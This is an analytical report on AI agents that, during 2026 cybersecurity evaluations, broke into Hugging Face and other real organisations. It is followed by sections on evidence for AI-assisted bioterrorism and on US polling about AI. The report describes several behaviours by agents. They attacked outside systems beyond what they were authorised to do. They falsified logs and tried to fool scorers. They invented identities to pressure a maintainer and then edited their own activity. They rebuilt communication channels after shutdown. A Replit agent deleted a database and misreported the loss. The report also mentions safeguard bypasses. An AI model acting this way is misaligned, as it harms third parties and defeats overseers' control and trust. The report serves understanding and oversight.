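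Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Its team of three, which included one person from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

According to METR, the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But many of the tasks had no solution. The benchmark's creators had not intended this, but they estimate that the specified flaw is useless for an attack in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

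OpenAI had meant to keep the agents from communicating, but on 8 July some of them started leaving notes for others in an internal service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

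Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they didn't simply submit it. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, and that the agents could have had a perfect score straight away.

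The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for the site left exposed online, and by the following afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60. METR's team did not have time to check the sorting carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the theft of answers, but on either account the agents were trying to get a passing mark.

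The agents did real but limited harm. They ran their own commands on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. They also used an account and a rented computing environment that belonged to customers of two other companies. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never took effect. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

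### What OpenAI missed

The behaviour had started in training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it, and the next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. Around 26 May a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run. Responders traced the activity to the run and identified the message board, but the on-call staff said the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought down the package service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI blocked the weakness the agents had used and replaced the service, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents had a new message board.

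OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. The Axios headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected its own data. On 19 July another alert, this time about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, led its staff to a store of files that contained Hugging Face credentials. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI found out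 it was responsible, twelve days after the agents set up the new board.

### Anthropic's review and the British test

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. In each of the six, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had said in its instructions that Claude had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

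The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 targeted a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned beforehand that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

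The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic suggests the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but admits that three uncontrolled cases can't establish this.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident that the UK institute discovered on 28 July in one of its own tests. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI has found no resulting harm. Its staff ended the runs within an hour of the first alert, but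 the behaviour had already been going on for three days.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It had also asked for the developers' filters to be turned off so that it could see what the models were capable of, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI notes that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

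### What the counts can say about ordinary use

| Test | Total | Outside authorised scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym, July 2026 | Tens of thousands of agents | About 1,200 used the message board; about 700 attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, review of past tests | 141,006 runs | 6 runs |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 9 runs |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 runs | 1 run |
| AISI, five other models | 44 runs | None |

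These figures don't show how often agents misbehave. Anthropic's work out at one run in about 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Claude might have got online, when the relevant total is the number of runs that gave it a real opportunity. Four of the six runs also came from a single exercise with an unlucky choice of company name. AISI's 10 runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

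The share of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents one counts. At most a few per cent of all the agents launched joined, but nearly 60 per cent of those that ever used the message board did. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined. The last figure is the most worrying, since it suggests that an agent's behaviour depended more on the other agents it was in contact with than on any stable tendency to attack outsiders.

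All these agents were doing hacking exercises with some safeguards off, and many of OpenAI's had far more time to work than its customers can buy. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The result is encouraging, but the experiments are preliminary and OpenAI was testing its own product. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Such activity could go unnoticed, however, because the organisations that found these cases did so by monitoring networks and reading transcripts, and few ordinary customers do either.

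Most of the known incidents from ordinary use are less dramatic. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collect cases like this, largely from news reports. They are useful for finding examples but are poor measures of frequency, because their totals rise when journalists take an interest in a subject, and nobody knows how many agents finished their work without trouble. Anthropic's April 2026 incident could not have appeared in any such list until the end of July.

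### The argument over the word

Reporters quickly adopted the word "rogue". The PBS news story *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) refers to OpenAI's "rogue models" without putting the phrase in quotation marks. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* says two of OpenAI's agents "went rogue", but two was the number of models, and METR later counted about 700 agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude "broke out" of an isolated environment, whereas Anthropic had described a connection that was open by mistake and had found no deliberate attempt to escape. The headline of Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* includes the phrase "a heap of deception", which AISI's account of the invented identities supports better than it supports "rogue".

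Some coverage erred in the other direction and played down the attack. A subheading in an earlier Fortune (2026) article said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. METR's transcripts contradict this, as many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Willison called the attack "accidental", which is true for OpenAI but doubtful for the agents. In the title of its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the two companies were partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation", without mentioning who had attacked whom.

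People have since used "rogue" to describe much more than break-ins. In one vendor's survey, over half of UK firms reported a "rogue" agent. If that many firms had experienced anything like the Hugging Face attack, it would already have been widely known. Most of them must have meant something much milder, perhaps closer to Lemkin's deleted database, and a count that combines both kinds of incident is of little use.

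One of the two main complaints about the word "rogue" is that it implies the agent has a will of its own. METR's evidence mostly supports this complaint, since the agents' reasoning was overwhelmingly about passing their test. They also showed little of the self-preservation that Bengio and others describe. Agents volunteered for experiments likely to crash them, and one coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath".

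Yet those same experiments count against the view that the agents were simply doing as they were told. An agent that gave up its own chance of passing to help the others had stopped pursuing the task OpenAI had set it. Some agents described this in their reasoning as altruism. One OpenAI researcher offered METR a simpler explanation, that the company had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings and the habit had carried over. METR could not investigate this. Summerfield's warning about reading human traits into other agents seems to apply here, because a sentence about altruism in a model's reasoning is weak evidence of a motive.

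The other complaint, which the facts support more strongly, is that "rogue" blames the software and hides what the company did. OpenAI set tasks that had no solution, gave thousands of agents a shared service they could use to communicate, let a run continue after an alert, and restarted the tests within days of a serious breach. It had also rewarded similar conduct in training. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program, found a way to copy it instead, and was rewarded for the result.

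But misconfiguration explains only how the agents got the opportunity. Their instructions prohibited what they did, and the agents wrote this themselves before doing it. Misconfiguration explains more in Anthropic's cases, where the instructions were false and set no limits on where Claude could look. Even so, it does not explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). That may be right, but Anthropic sells the model and so has a reason to prefer this diagnosis.

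Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This is hard to believe of OpenAI, which had to admit that it missed several alerts and found out about its own attack partly from the victim.

If "rogue" means only that an agent did something its operators had not authorised, the Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies. The other cases are less clear, because Anthropic and AISI had been vague about what the agents were allowed to do. But most readers will take "rogue" to mean more than acting without authorisation.

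### Were the incidents warnings of loss of control?

People who see the incidents as an early form of loss of control point to how well the agents coordinated, how they concealed things and how persistent they were.

The agents' coordination is well documented. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board during its active periods, and others passed work further down. Agents agreed on rules for vetoing one another's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, began signing their messages. METR believes they reached several goals together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. It is less clear how much coordination helped, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer and spent much of their effort on theories that turned out to be wrong. At least once, an agent proposed emailing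 a real researcher and another vetoed the idea as social engineering. The veto held, but such restraint was rare.

At least a fifth of the agents METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified some entries, all apparently as small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. This discrepancy needs an explanation, although the two may be referring to different logs, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it wrote its own.

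The agents aimed their tampering at the automated scorer. They also often tried to get around automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people, such as a harmless-sounding label on a malicious change. AISI's single agent, which invented identities, is better evidence that a model will deceive humans to complete a task, although AISI cannot say when the agent understood that the people were real. None of the agents at OpenAI tried to tell anyone what was going on, and METR's search found only three to six that considered reporting the others' behaviour.

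The persistence came partly from individual agents refusing to give up. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It also came from what agents left behind. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, and agents trained while it existed built another two days later. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. No single agent had to survive for this to happen, so shutting down the ones that misbehave may not be enough.

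The episode seems to have been a temporary and partial loss of control, which lasted as long as it did because nobody was watching closely enough. The agents ignored their instructions, and OpenAI's attempt to correct the problem in early July had no lasting effect. Stopping the agents was easier than directing them. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, ended at the same moment, and the attack faded. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, though it doesn't know why. When Hugging Face cancelled the remaining agents' access, some waited for it to come back. OpenAI disabled the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts within hours of understanding the situation on 20 July. The episode is not evidence that agents can resist people who are trying to stop them, because these agents barely tried to.

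There are also reasons for caution about METR's findings. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. It made errors and tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint, so it may have made them look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were affected by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

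One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Calling it a major warning shot is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the claim that it might be the last is a forecast about future systems, which the investigation was not designed to test. The investigation also did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or exactly how training produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine both questions after incidents like this one, and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

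## How real is AI-assisted bioterrorism, and what has the fear of it changed?

The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were doing hacking exercises that did not involve biology. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a bioweapons project on its own. The fear of AI-assisted bioterrorism is about people using AI, and how much AI might help them depends heavily on what they can already do.

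### Whom AI might help

In the best-known scenario, a novice uses a chatbot to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay from early 2026 in which Dario Amodei argued that anyone can gain a powerful AI's intelligence by renting it, including people of ordinary ability who want to do harm. He fears that if many such people have an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. Biological attacks are rare partly because few people have both the desire and the skill to carry one out, and AI might supply the skill.

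AI might also make trained teams working for states or well-equipped groups more productive. These teams already have laboratories and materials, and they can tell when an answer is wrong. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, considers this the most serious concern today, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek summary of an analysis in The Guardian. In her view, AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it.

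In a more distant scenario, researchers might design entirely new pathogens or toxins with specialised models, which learn from DNA and other biological data instead of mainly from text. Scientists from Stanford and the Arc Institute have used one called Evo2 to design viruses that do not exist in nature. It generated hundreds of thousands of genomes, 16 of which led to working viruses, according to enikos.gr's summary of a New York Times analysis. The viruses infect only bacteria, and Evo2's developers did not train it on viruses that infect humans. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that chatbots like Claude have so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk. The article presented future, more capable specialised models as the larger concern.

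Lentzos and Endy both seem less worried about today's novice than many people in the public debate are, but many security specialists see it differently. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of over 100 national security specialists. They said the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled actors and states. Seventy per cent thought either that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or that it will within two to three years.

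Nearly all the published experiments concern the novice, probably because students are much easier to recruit than weapons scientists.

### Tests on paper

In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked students with no scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Digi24, a Romanian news outlet relaying The Guardian, reports that within an hour the chatbots had named four possible pathogens, explained how people might obtain them using synthetic DNA, and identified suppliers that might not check orders properly. The researchers stressed that this did not mean the students could have made any of the pathogens. The exercise also had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure how much more the chatbots helped than a search engine would have.

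RAND, an American research institute, made that comparison in a study published in January 2024. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, but there were so few teams that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 biologists and students around the same time. Those who had GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but chance could explain the difference.

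Models have since become much better at written tests. The non-profit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it. Novices with AI scored 28 per cent, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The novices would probably have done better by copying a good model's answers. Perhaps they did not know what to ask or which answers to trust.

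Written tests may also exaggerate what the models themselves can do. In December 2025 AISI reported that leading models had exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. But they still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). AISI cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

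### The laboratory trial

Making a virus takes manual skill as well as information. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies past state weapons programmes, says they depended on practical experience that written instructions cannot convey. The non-profit Active Site tested whether chatbots could help novices overcome their lack of such experience.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,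 and ran without their usual safety filters. The five tasks together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus common in research. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no training in the laboratory techniques.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

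Too few people in either group succeeded for this to show that chatbots are useless to novices. The researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and recruited enough people to detect a difference that large. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result is correspondingly wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

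Some other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval therefore includes the possibilities that AI had no effect or reduced the chance of success, although they put the probability that it helped at about 85 per cent. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance.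 Even so, the AI models of mid-2025 probably did not triple a novice's chance of completing a typical task, but they might have doubled it.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the cell culture task, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

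The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic alone has since released Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. People are also getting more practice with chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

It is also hard to say whether the trial was easier or harder than a real attempt. Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials and join the steps into one project, but might have more than eight weeks. Everyone in the trial was a novice, so the results have almost no bearing on the trained teams that worry Lentzos.

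### What developers and their testers say

AI companies test their own models for dangerous knowledge before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

By 2026 Anthropic was also unsure whether its models could help trained scientists do dangerous research. It writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that tests had clearly placed its 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with such research, but that it cannot give the same assurance about current models. It released Fable 5 with filters that block a wide range of biological research questions. This uncertainty is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't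 show that the models provide such help. The company also designs and marks many of these tests itself.

Some of the experts who test chatbots for AI companies have been more alarmed. In April 2026 several of them described their conversations with the chatbots to The New York Times, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

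The companies' reply is weaker than it sounds. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that getting all the information in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them. But the conversations do not show what a novice could do, because Relman could recognise a good answer and many participants in the Active Site trial could not. His experience is better evidence of what chatbots might offer a trained scientist.

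### The known cases

Biological weapons have killed very few people since the Second World War, as far as anyone knows. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that nobody knows how many plots failed or how many people gave up because the work was too hard. There is therefore no reliable baseline for detecting an increase due to AI.

The clearest allegation of terrorist use comes from India, where police in 2025 investigated a suspected plot to make ricin, a deadly toxin found in castor beans. They suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn how, according to Digi24. It is unclear whether the AI tools made any difference. People made ricin long before chatbots existed, and in 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing it to President Obama and others. Ricin also does not spread from person to person, so a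 successful attack would not have caused the kind of pandemic Amodei warns about.

The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved working scientists.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Possible legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity | Filters blocked help with the grant application; Claude later helped edit the research write-ups | Vaccines and treatments |
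| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Older, weaker models helped with study design, data analysis and writing | Early warning of a natural pandemic strain |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Weakening the virus |
| Toxins in animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and software to optimise the molecules | Painkillers and other drugs |
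| Redesigned toxins | Helped with several projects and with progress reports | Mostly new treatments |

Claude saved these researchers time, but Anthropic describes no result they could not have reached without it. Anthropic judged the uplift in the bird flu case to be limited and mostly clerical. The orthopoxvirus application would presumably have taken a person much longer than an hour, although writing an application is very different from doing the experiments. The venom and toxin projects are harder to judge, because Claude helped with the research itself and Anthropic does not estimate how much Claude contributed.

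The suspicion came partly from how the researchers behaved. They got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries, and one project was planned for a military research institute. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of some substances vague. But a scientist in a blocked country has an obvious innocent reason to hide their location, since they want to use the product. Anthropic says it does not claim that any of these people intended harm. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

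Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement because it withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries. It did so partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That headline overstates the evidence. Anthropic banned accounts in all five cases, but its biological filters, which it had designed mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, largely let the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin work through. Anthropic concluded that the cases were not evidence of imminent threats from Claude's help.

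These cases are much closer to Lentzos's scenario than to Amodei's. They show that scientists doing potentially dangerous research want the best AI models and will go to some trouble to get them. It is not known whether any of that research is part of a weapons programme.

### A novel, and then real anthrax

Fear of biological attack affected American policy long before chatbots existed. In *Germs* (2001), the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad write that President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 thriller about an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials whether it was plausible. He met with scientists in April 1998, and the next month announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines.

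This resembles the story of Reagan and *WarGames*, and there are similar reasons to doubt that the fiction was decisive. A Japanese cult had attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and Iraq had admitted the same year that it had made biological weapons. Some officials and scientists had spent years arguing for better preparation. The novel probably made Clinton more receptive to them.

A real attack had a much larger effect. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion to several billion dollars and stayed high for years after the public stopped worrying about anthrax.

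Some of that spending may have added to the danger, because it paid for more laboratories and more people to work with dangerous pathogens. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked at the army's own biodefence laboratory, although a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the attack came from someone with the kind of access that the spending then gave to more people.

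### From test tubes to MI5

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container to the building next to the West Wing to brief White House officials. According to RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The commentary treats this as a demonstration of how rapidly AI had collapsed the barriers to such weapons. But Casagrande was an expert, and his demonstration left out the assembly. Most people in the later laboratory trial could not complete even a simplified version of that step with a harmless virus.

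In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that, if progress continued, AI systems might be able to fill in the missing knowledge needed for large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. No such attack was known by the end of that period, in July 2026, but Amodei had predicted a capability, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Active Site trial, two years after his testimony, found that AI gave modest help at most. A year after the trial, his company said it could no longer rule out that its models would meaningfully help a trained scientist. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the newer models.

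Several clauses of Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed biological risk. It required developers of models trained mainly on biological data to report to the government if training used more than a thousandth of the computing power that triggered reporting for other models. It also told agencies that fund life-science research to make recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening means checking whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

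Progress on screening has been slow. The White House published a framework in April 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His AI Action Plan that July supported a screening requirement for institutions that receive federal money. Britain issued guidance in October 2024 recommending that suppliers screen both customers and orders. The guidance is voluntary, although EconoTimes reports that the government sees making it mandatory as an option. In June 2026 scientists and AI company executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on synthetic DNA production. That October, Digi24, citing The Guardian, still described screening as largely voluntary.

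Some general AI laws cover the misuse of AI for biological weapons, but governments have adopted few measures aimed specifically at it. Inglesby's statement to The Guardian that no country yet had official policies to protect against such misuse is therefore slightly too strong. The Trump administration has also cut some biodefence funding and left important jobs unfilled, according to SFist.

The most prominent official warning came on 13 October 2026, in the annual speech by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that the misuse he gave most weight was AI's potential to "change the stakes" on biological weapons. Answering questions afterwards, he said AI might give unsophisticated terrorists knowledge they had long wanted, or might generate pathogens nobody had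 seen before. Lentzos puts a different scenario first.

McCallum may know things the public does not, but he gave no evidence of an AI-assisted biological plot and said the danger was "not yet realised". Headlines about the speech tended to leave this out, though CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) included the qualifier "could".

McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, based at MI5, to assess risks from AI in general. It will draw on AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Creating it placed no new obligations on AI developers or DNA suppliers.

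### Are the measures worth having if chatbots add little?

The case for screening DNA orders barely depends on chatbots. In 2016, without using chatbots, Canadian scientists recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had disappeared from nature, from DNA ordered from a company. Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, compares biological weapons to nuclear ones, saying a physics graduate could sketch a bomb but couldn't get the uranium. He thinks AI would make little difference to someone who already had the materials and facilities. If he is right, controlling the materials is more important than controlling chatbots.

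When screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen, and the chatbots in the MIT exercise helped with that search. A legal requirement to screen would close most of this gap within a country, although suppliers abroad could still sell to anyone. Screening software can also miss dangerous sequences redesigned with AI. It would need regular updates, but it would still stop many simpler attempts.

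Preparing for an attack can be useful even if no attack comes. American biodefence money helped pay for a safer smallpox vaccine, which health authorities used against the mpox outbreak of 2022. Better disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would also help against natural pandemics. The expansion of research on dangerous pathogens after 2001 is harder to defend on these grounds, because it created risks of its own.

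The value of chatbot filters, by contrast, depends almost entirely on uplift. A narrow filter that stops novices from asking about known weapons does little harm, so even a small chance of preventing a disaster could justify it. Broader filters like those on Fable 5 also block legitimate scientists, some of whom warn that tighter restrictions could slow the discovery of medicines. These filters only work well if other companies have them too. In the chikungunya case, the platform the researchers were using sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Researchers at an AI security company also bypassed the safeguards on two Chinese Kimi models and got them to give information about making biological weapons.

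Anthropic now argues that it can safely offer advanced biological help only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This would resemble how DNA suppliers screen their customers. Such checks seem more promising than inferring intent from users' questions, which Anthropic could not do with confidence even after investigating its five cases. They would help less against a state laboratory with respectable credentials.

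Inglesby wants governments to require independent tests of new models before release. Uncertainty about uplift is a good reason to do this, because the tests could show whether the more expensive restrictions are necessary. Laboratory trials are more informative than written tests, which seem to exaggerate what novices can do, but the trials take much longer. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, by which time the companies had released newer models.

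## How worried is the public, and what does it want done?

Most Americans are worried about AI and would like companies to develop it more slowly. Most already felt this way before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and polls since then show little change. But AI ranks low when voters are asked which issues matter most to them.

### The polls of autumn 2026

From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said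 so about competing with China, President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over the four days ending 20 September, just over a week after Amodei's essay calling for slower development. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. 39 per cent thought AI's effect on society was negative and 11 per cent thought it was positive. The other half were unsure or did not answer.

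Three weeks later Ipsos asked 2,545 adults a similar question for ABC News and The Washington Post, with very different results. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent good, with almost nobody undecided. The second poll probably gave people less room to avoid choosing, since it is very unlikely that half the country made up its mind in three weeks. Many of those who chose probably had only mild opinions, as just 17 per cent called AI "extremely" bad for society and half said it was good for them personally. The 11 per cent figure therefore makes the public look more hostile to AI than it is.

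### Did the events of 2026 change opinion?

At least about as many people said "too fast" before the summer's break-ins and the warnings that followed, so the 64 per cent who said it in September doesn't appear to be a reaction to them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent in February. Pew also recorded 16 per cent as "not sure", which if anything should have lowered its result. YouGov (2026) got 71 per cent in early May.

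Opinion on regulation looks just as stable. In February and March, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. In October, two-thirds told ABC's pollsters that the federal government was not doing enough.

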